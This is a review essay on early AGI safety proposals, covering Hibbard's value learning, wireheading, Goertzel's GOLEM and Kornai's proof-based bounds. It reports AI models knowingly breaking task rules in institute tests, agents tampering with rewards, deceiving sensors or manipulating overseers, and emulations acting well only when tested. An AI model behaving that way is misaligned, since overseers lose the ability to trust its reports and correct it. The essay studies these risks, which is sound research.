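Bill Hibbard's prize-winning paper from AGI-12 tried to define a safe goal mathematically. In the framework that Hibbard (2012) used in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation, and the record of both is its history, *h*. A utility function *u* gives each history a number from 0 to 1. The agent values a history by adding its utility to that of the best future it expects:

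v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here *ha* is the history followed by action *a*, *hao* adds the observation *o* that comes next, and *ρ(o | ha)* is the probability of that observation. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later utility. The agent takes the action with the highest *v(ha)*.

To find the probabilities, the agent needs a model of its environment. It picks the program *q* with the highest value of P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|), where P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce the observations in the history and |q| is its length in bits. Each extra bit divides the score by four, so the agent favours shorter programs. Hibbard proved that a finite search can find the best program. A program that simply lists the observations produces them with probability 1, so if it is *n* bits long, it scores 4^(−n). Any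 longer program scores less, so the agent only needs to check programs of up to *n* bits. Even so, the search would take far too long to carry out in practice.

Hibbard then considered how an agent that maximises a reward signal could falsify its own observations. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a chess agent. A reward-maximising agent would try to make its sensors report the maximum reward, whereas an agent whose utility depends on the state of the board would try to win. Hibbard therefore defined utility by the state of the world in the agent's model. This is easiest when engineers supply the model, as with a self-driving car. Hibbard explained in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that if an agent learns its own model, its designers must define utility by procedures that work on whatever model it learns.

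Hibbard was less troubled by Omohundro's drives, which he called "unintended instrumental actions", because an agent has no motive apart from its utility function. If utility rises with human health and well-being, the agent has no reason to take resources from people when doing so would harm them. Safety then depends on the utility function, and people cannot write down their own values accurately. Hibbard noted that translation programs that learned from large samples of real language had outperformed programs built on linguists' rules, and he suggested learning human values statistically too.

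But an AI must be powerful to learn human values accurately, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows those values. Hibbard's solution was to use two agents. The first only observes people and reports a model of the world that includes each person's values. It doesn't predict what people will do with this model, so it has no reason to distort the report. The second acts in the world. It shows simulated people an interactive picture of a possible future, asks them to rate it from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings with extra weight on improving the lowest ones.

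The agent might change people so that they were easier to please. To prevent this, Hibbard had it judge futures by the values people held when it started, and count only people who existed then. He also suggested updating the values and the set of people from time to time, and admitted that this could bring new risks.

In the first stage, the observing agent must not act, so "many safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" talk to people on its behalf. This is a serious weakness because the method for making a safe AI assumes that safe, human-level AI already exists.

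Hibbard admitted that he could not prove that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argued that none of its unintended actions would cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction almost the lowest possible rating. His conclusion does not follow for an agent that maximises an expected score. Suppose people rate the present at 0.5. A gamble with a 99% chance of a future rated 0.9 and a 1% chance of extinction has an expected rating of 0.891, so the agent would choose it over the present.

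Seven years later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under control. It proposes three principles: a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should begin uncertain about what they are, and should learn about them from human behaviour. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) matched each principle to his own 2012 paper. He said his paper had been largely forgotten and saw the agreement as "a form of vindication". Hibbard and Russell also both suggested showing people possible futures and asking what they think of them.

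Hibbard's approach matches Russell's first and third principles well, but the second less closely. Russell wanted the machine to stay uncertain while it acts, so that it has a reason to accept correction. Hibbard dealt with the agent's ignorance mainly by keeping it from acting until it had learned. He also acknowledged that his paper did not cite research on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do.

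### Learning values from mature agents

In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) rejected Hibbard's division into two stages. They argued that no model of human values can be final, because new people with unknown values will be born. They also argued that an "infant" AGI does not need to be perfectly safe, because it does not yet understand the world well enough to form a dangerous plan, and that its values and abilities should grow together.

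The starting point was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of *l* bits a weight of 2^(−l), so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest total reward, averaged over those programs using these weights. In theory it can learn any environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run it exactly. Its reward comes from outside, so AIXI might seize the channel that delivers the reward or force people to send high rewards.

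Potapov and Rodionov proposed using rewards only to start an agent's learning. The agent would sort its observations into more and more general states, attach values to those states, and then pursue them for their own sake. They compared this to how parents raise children, appealing to the values a child already has to build more complex ones.

They tested part of the idea in a small simulated world of ten levels, with five states on each. The agent received ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 and, during a teaching period, a penalty of 100 for one dangerous action. They then reshuffled the ordinary rewards and compared three agents, only one of which still received the penalty. The second learned only from the new rewards, and the third also added the values it had memorised during teaching to its reward. The table shows how often each agent reached the dangerous state.

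| World | Penalty continues | Penalty stops | Penalty stops, learned values kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions have fixed results | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Actions have random results | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Random results, regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The agent that kept its learned values did about as well as the one that still received the penalty. But the dangerous action never changed, so the test shows that an agent can remember a value, not that it can apply the value to an unfamiliar danger.

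In further experiments, one agent inferred a second agent's preferences without seeing its actions. The first agent repeated one action in one state and measured how often it returned to that state, assuming that the second agent was steering towards what it preferred. The second agent then did almost as well as when the first received the second's rewards directly.

Potapov and Rodionov assumed that the mature agents have perfect values, though people do not. They left open how to combine the values of different agents, and which things count as agents. They noted that if the universe can be described as an agent, a universally empathic AI would adopt its goals, and they asked whether that would be safe. Their argument about infancy also requires someone to notice when infancy ends.

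### Tampering with the reward

Roman Yampolskiy doubted that an agent would keep to the right goal even if its designers managed to specify it. It might "wirehead", a term from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward centre and lost interest in food and water. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes two examples from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. One night Eurisko began to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and met its new goal by doing nothing. Another time, it produced a rule that searched for highly rated rules and listed itself as one of their sources, so that it received credit for their success.

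A more capable agent would have more options. It could trigger its reward directly, deceive its own sensors, or replace a hard goal with an easy one. It could raise the reward for an action from one point to a million. It might also manipulate the people who control the reward, or kill them so that nobody could reduce it. Yampolskiy reviewed a range of defences and found problems with all the main ones:

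| Defence | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|
| Hide or hard-wire the reward function | A superintelligence could break in or get someone else to do so |
| Make any change to it expire | The agent can keep making new changes |
| Make the agent indifferent to changes in its goals | It could still act indirectly or through others |
| Let competition eliminate agents that wirehead | A superintelligence may have no competitors |
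| Have the agent learn its utility function | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
| Tie utility to the real world, as Hibbard proposed | It is not obvious how to do this |

Many researchers thought advanced systems would not tamper with their own measures of success. They argued that a chess machine that understands what winning means would leave its win counter alone, because adding to it wins no games. Yampolskiy replied that the machine would have to predict the effects of changing itself. Even if it is right 99% of the time, a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second will go wrong almost immediately.

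The arithmetic assumes that the machine considers rewriting itself at every decision and that every mistake is dangerous. A cautious machine could change itself rarely and reject any change it was unsure of. But Yampolskiy is right that a machine could want to keep a goal and still fail to keep it.

Most tests of current models measure cheating on tasks rather than wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, where an agent tampers with the measurement itself, from ordinary reward hacking, where it exploits a measure that works as designed but captures the real aim badly. Better measures can help with reward hacking, but preventing wireheading requires designs in which an agent cannot control its own reward.

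Britain's AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules prohibited. The researchers did not prompt any model to cheat. An automated monitor read the models' reasoning and actions, and since it may have missed some cases, the results are minimum estimates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that some models recognised that an action was against the rules and took it anyway.

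According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable. The institute warned that more capable models could do more harm by cheating, even if they cheat no more often, because they could find methods that are harder to detect.

These results show that a model can recognise a rule and still break it. They do not confirm Yampolskiy's prediction, because a model that breaks a rule to complete a task has not taken control of its own reward.

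### GOLEM and goals that survive rewriting

Ben Goertzel's article considered an AI that rewrites its own program. His design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), is a framework that designers could put around many kinds of AI system. Goertzel later described its parts as follows:

- The Operating Program controls what the system does at present.
- The Searcher looks for better programs.
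- The Predictor estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to each possible future.
- The Goal Evaluator scores how well each future fulfils the goal.
- The Historical Repository stores the system's past, and the Memory Manager decides what to keep there.
- The Tester checks how well a candidate Predictor would have forecast that past.
- The Metaprogram uses the Searcher to find new versions of the other programs, and chooses the Operating Program most likely to achieve the goal.

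Each new program is therefore chosen by how likely it is to achieve the existing goal. If the current program has a 70% chance of achieving the goal and a candidate has a 90% chance, the candidate replaces it. A highly intelligent program that would pursue something else scores badly and would be rejected. Goertzel used "steadfastness" to mean keeping the initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent, and argued informally that GOLEM may have this property.

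In the fixed version of GOLEM, the Metaprogram, the Tester, the Goal Evaluator and the structure of the repository never change, while in the adaptive version any part can. Goertzel thought the fixed version would be easier to prove safe, but found it peculiar to bind an advanced system permanently to requirements set by far less intelligent ones. Both versions depend heavily on the Predictor. The Tester can check the Predictor's forecasts only against the past, but a system that has greatly improved itself will face situations unlike anything in its records.

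Goertzel himself came to doubt that fixing parts of an AI system would reliably constrain it. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argued that the adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system might persuade or bribe someone to change them. He proposed instead to give the system "metagoals", which are goals about how its other goals may change.

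One version relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If each round of changes brings any two possible states closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeated rounds will lead to a single state that no longer changes. This would make the goals stable, but the theorem does not ensure that they will settle near where they began. Goertzel only sketched the proofs and did not expect absolute guarantees.

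An earlier theoretical design, the Gödel machine, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), practical systems built on language models have since replaced such proofs with tests, and some keep the new versions that score best on a benchmark. A higher score does not show that a new version is safe, and selecting by score could even favour a version that has learned to cheat on the benchmark.

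## Papers on machine ethics and brain emulation

Several of the designs for safe goals assume that a machine could learn the right moral values and keep them. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, argued that machine ethics cannot guarantee good behaviour, though it may make it more likely in some situations. He attributed this to the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any real agent, and the complexity of the world.

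### Why machine ethics offers no guarantee

Some ethical dilemmas may have no right answer. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) cites Brundage on this point and explains it mathematically. If all moral values reduce to one, such as happiness, then in principle one could rank every possible action in a single order. If there are several independent values, the order is only partial. There might then be no way to rank protecting a patient's health against respecting her wish to refuse medicine, and no machine, however intelligent, could find the better option.

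Computing power matters because a machine can seldom compare all its possible actions. A machine that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible plans, and comparing them at a billion plans a second would take about 3,200 years. It has to use shortcuts, which sometimes give wrong answers. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) treats this as a trade-off between the best decision and a feasible one. The practical difficulty of a moral problem also depends heavily on the agent's design, time, memory and knowledge, which makes it difficult to define moral competence in general.

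Because the world is complex, machines make mistakes even when their moral reasoning is sound. A robot that would never knowingly hurt anyone may fail to notice a person in the room, or fail to foresee the effects of its action in a complicated social situation.

All of this applies to people too, yet nobody concludes that moral education is useless. Brundage's conclusion is therefore convincing but modest. Cave and colleagues pointed out that the case for machine ethics depends only on the claim that gradual progress will improve machines' decisions. They did see a reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people, because one driver's small but systematic mistake affects few others, while a large manufacturer would repeat it in every car it sold.

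Brundage also claimed that machine ethics would not be enough to ensure good social outcomes even if someone "solved" it at a technical level. Cave and colleagues described several related dangers. Malicious designers or hackers could corrupt a moral machine. Programmers could spread one group's values across the world, perhaps unintentionally. People who leave moral decisions to machines could also lose the skill of making them, much as pilots who rely on automation can lose flying skills and then have to take over in the hardest cases.

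The loss of skill seems to support Brundage best, because it could happen even if the machines always chose well. Corruption supports him less, since a full technical solution would presumably include some protection against tampering.

Cave and colleagues also distinguished between behaving acceptably and reasoning about ethics, which people often confuse. A cash machine behaves acceptably because its designers limited what it can pay out and to whom. Moral reasoning becomes useful when designers can neither write a complete rule nor list in advance the situations a machine will face.

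OpenAI gave a similar reason for revising its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In its October 2026 post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said it had retired much of its detailed style guidance and organised the document around five values, because more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. The limits Brundage describes apply to judgment at least as much as to rules. But OpenAI also kept firm boundaries and human oversight, which is roughly what someone who accepted his argument would do.

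### Kornai's method of bounds

András Kornai, of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and Boston University, wanted the guarantee that Brundage thought impossible, but he asked for much less than a complete ethics. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) proposed to prove only that AGI would not threaten humanity's existence. His "method of bounds" involves finding firm limits on what a system can do, rather than predicting exactly what it will do.

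He illustrated the method with a library. Someone owns 1,000 books, wants to keep the best 500, and has a computer that can assess a billion selections a second. A crude lower bound on the number of selections is enough to show that the computer will never finish, and the argument for it is short and almost impossible to get wrong. There are 2^1000 ways to keep any number of books from 0 to 1,000. Sorting these by the number of books kept gives 1,001 groups, and the group that keeps 500 is the largest, so it must contain more than 2^1000 / 1,001 selections. That is over 10^298, and checking them would take more than 10^289 seconds, far longer than the lifetime of the universe. A better computer would not help, since by one estimate the whole universe can perform only about 10^120 operations.

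Kornai then asked how reliable a safeguard against AGI would have to be. His appendix starts from the five great mass extinctions of the past half billion years, which put the background rate at about one every 10^8 years. Kornai wanted the risk from AGI to be below this background risk, just as designers of radioactive equipment try to keep emissions well below natural background radiation. He imagined an AGI that could press a fatal button and treated each logic operation as a chance to press it. He assumed that a processor can perform at most one operation per Planck time, an extremely short unit from fundamental physics, and put this at 10^56 operations a year. Over 10^8 years that makes 10^64 operations, so he allowed at most one error in 10^64, before adding any safety margin.

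The calculation overstates the number of Planck times in a year, which is about 6 × 10^50, not 10^56, so the limit should be about one error in 10^59. This makes little difference to his argument. Even for an ordinary processor of the time, which he estimated at about 10^17 operations a year, the same reasoning would allow only one error in 10^25.

Kornai thought no physical safeguard could meet such a standard. He compared safeguards with physicists' best measurements, such as that of the electron's magnetism, which are accurate to about one part in 10^12 and take at least two decades of work to improve by a digit. But the accuracy of measurements does not limit the reliability of safeguards. Eleven independent locks that each fail once in a million times would all fail together only once in 10^66. Kornai's distrust of physical safeguards is still reasonable, because a clever AGI would look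 for a weakness that the locks share, and then they would not be independent.

Relying on mathematics also carries risk. Kornai counted three documented errors in at most three million papers in mathematics and physics, and concluded that the error rate was at least one in a million. He was especially wary of very long proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, a major result in algebra that took about 100 people and 20,000 pages. He imagined offering its supporters $100 each if the proof was correct and instant death if it was not, and he didn't expect many to accept. He therefore wanted a short proof that many people could check, like the proof of Sylow's first theorem, a basic result about the structure of finite groups. No AGI can construct a group that violates the theorem, whatever its goals or intelligence. Kornai wanted to bind AGIs to an ethical principle "the same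 way".

### From purposes to rights

For the principle, Kornai turned to the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept a version of the Golden Rule or contradict themselves. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, in my own sense of "good".
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
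4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, whether or not anyone else does.
6. Other agents who act for purposes have the same right.
7. Every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth concluded that an agent must respect the freedom and well-being of those it affects as well as its own, which he called the principle of generic consistency. Kornai noticed that the third step of Gewirth's argument resembles Omohundro's argument about drives. Omohundro saw the drives as a reason to fear such agents, while Gewirth used the need for freedom and well-being to argue that agents must respect others.

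Most of the difficulty is in the fifth step. A chess robot needs electricity to play, but it could want electricity without thinking that anyone has a duty to supply it. Gewirth tried to answer both people who deny that there are any rights and people who claim rights only for themselves. The second group seems easier to answer. If I have a right simply because I am an agent, it is hard to see why another agent would lack it.

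Kornai quoted two critics of Gewirth's argument. E. J. Bond objected that Gewirth had "reduced" moral evil to logical error. Kornai welcomed this result, because if wickedness is a form of incompetence, more competent AGIs will restrain less competent ones. Kai Nielsen thought the argument "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find the mistake. Neither critic's remark identifies a faulty step, but the burden of proof is on Gewirth, whose full argument is 380 pages long. Kornai wanted to settle the dispute by turning the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check. He acknowledged that this would be hard, partly because Gewirth's agents have unlimited time to think, whereas real ones often have to act before they can work out the consequences.

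Kornai admitted that even a flawless proof would leave three difficulties. One is that an AGI might accept the principle but not recognise humans as agents, just as most people feel free to poison termites. Kornai suggested building the ability to recognise agents so deeply into an AGI that it would be hard to remove, or proving that any rational agent ought to have it.

An AGI might also refuse to be rational. The philosopher Robert Nozick had pointed out that someone who doesn't mind being called irrational can ignore the best arguments, and people often do what they know they shouldn't. The comparison with Sylow's theorem fails here because an agent can violate a moral principle even if rejecting it is a contradiction, while nobody can build a group that violates the theorem. The models that knowingly broke rules in the British AI Security Institute's tests are some evidence of this problem.

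The remaining difficulty is that the proof depends on its rules of inference, and an AGI might use others. Kornai hoped for a further theorem, that any system of logic that could prove more than the one he used would also prove Gewirth's principle. AGIs that rejected the principle would then reason less powerfully and lose out to those that accepted it. He had no such theorem and called these remarks "rather speculative". Even if it were proved, an AGI with weaker logic might still win because it had better hardware or more resources.

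### When proofs became cheap

In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof for the Principle of Generic Consistency in Isabelle/HOL*, which encodes Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. They had to state precisely, as axioms, what it means for a purpose to be good and for one agent to interfere with another. The computer could then confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true.

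Kornai kept to his approach in *Safety without alignment* (2023), written with Michael Bukatin and Zsolt Zombori. They argued that an AGI's agreement with human values may fade as it develops, while its rationality can only increase, so it is safer to base its ethics on its rationality. They proposed developing such systems as theorem provers in a closed environment, an idea already in the 2014 article.

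In 2014 the labour involved was a serious obstacle. Kornai gave two examples of proofs that people had formalised in Coq, another proof checker:

| Theorem | Lines of Coq | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| Sylow's first theorem | 350 | 2 people, 2 weeks |
| Feit–Thompson theorem (groups of odd order) | About 170,000 | 15 people, 6 years, many part-time |

By 2026 AI had removed much of this obstacle. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day, and OpenAI published both that month with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. If a valid formal version of Gewirth's argument exists, finding and checking it may no longer take years.

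Now that proofs are faster to produce, the harder part of Kornai's programme is establishing whether the premises fit real AI systems. Gewirth's argument applies to an "I" that acts voluntarily and regards its purposes as good. Kornai noted that a loose coalition of AGIs might deny being a single "I". A language model that works through many copies at once raises the same problem, and it is unclear whether it regards anything as good when it carries out a task. Lean can check every inference in the proof, but people would have to study the system itself to learn whether the first two steps are true of it.

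### The moral status of emulations

Kornai asked whether machines would respect people's rights. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg of FHI considered what people would owe to emulations of animal and human brains. In the emulations he had in mind, the parts of the software affect one another in essentially the same way as the parts of the scanned brain, so an emulation might feel pain as well as behave like the original.

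Sandberg, who had worked as a computational neuroscientist, told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that he came to the question one evening when he turned off his computer, realised he was deleting a simulated neural network, and wondered whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was stepping on, but that a complex enough network might deserve concern.

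He didn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it. He therefore proposed what he called a principle of analogy. Under this principle, according to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Researchers could give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers or leave its pain system out of the model.

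This rule is sensible when precautions are easy to take. Giving emulated mice virtual painkillers takes little effort, and withholding them could cause a great deal of suffering if the mice do feel pain, especially as researchers can run many copies. The choice is harder when the experiment is about pain, because a model without a pain system is no longer a faithful copy of the animal.

One objection is that emulations may have no feelings. Chomanski (2022) reports in *Sims and Vulnerability* that Eric Mandelbaum has argued that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. A model that left out those details might behave correctly and feel nothing. Sandberg accepted that the feasibility of emulation depends on open philosophical and scientific questions, and he saw trying to build one as a way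 of testing them. He suggested that asking a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain would start to provide relevant information. But a faithful copy of a person would reproduce whatever makes the person claim to be conscious, so it would make the same claim even if it felt nothing. Its answer would be better evidence that the copy was accurate than that it could feel.

Human emulations would also make the principle of analogy much more demanding to follow. Flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations. Sandberg argued that if it would be wrong to let a person in that condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Researchers might end up caring for many emulated "patients" who need large resources, have no realistic hope of a cure and can teach them nothing more about the technology. Scanning would probably destroy the original brain, and Sandberg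 compared this to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

Copying and restoring people would also complicate the law and ordinary ideas about death. Sandberg asked whether a contract binds every copy of the person who signed it, and whether someone could win an election by making copies of themselves to vote. An emulation that is destroyed and restored from a backup loses only the memories it formed after the backup. He called this a partial death and thought it might not be as bad as an ordinary one.

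Emulations would also be unusually easy to harm. Sandberg pointed out that anyone with access to their computer could change or erase them, or copy them without their knowledge. Chomanski compared making an emulation to creating a child with a hidden device that lets one person alter the child's mood and intelligence, or kill the child, at the press of a button. He thought this would be acceptable in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but clearly wrong in a world of cruel people. In the real world, then, much depends on the institutions that protect emulations. He favoured several competing institutions over a single central authority. This is a useful addition to Sandberg's principle, which applies to how researchers treat an emulation but does not stop anyone else from mistreating it.

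### Shulman's question and the state of emulation

The same features that make emulations vulnerable could make them easier to control. Carl Shulman gave a talk at AGI-Impacts titled "Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?" Emulations could be untrustworthy because a perfect copy of a human brain would be no more honest than the human, and an imperfect copy might be worse.

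There is some reason to hope the answer is yes. Researchers could give the same emulation many different tests, restore it from a backup so that it forgot each one, and compare the work of separate copies. But an untrustworthy emulation might behave well whenever it suspected a test, and copies of the same mind could share the same motive to sabotage the work. These methods would also conflict with Sandberg's principle. If emulations deserve the same treatment as people, then repeatedly deceiving them and erasing their memories would be a serious wrong, hard to justify even as a way of making later emulations safe.

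Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. An emulation also needs more than a map of connections. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, still described emulation of a whole human brain as something that will plausibly happen. Both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes the technology. The foundation's list of ethical problems includes whether developers may discard imperfect versions while they look for one that works, which is close to Sandberg's worry about brain-damaged emulations.
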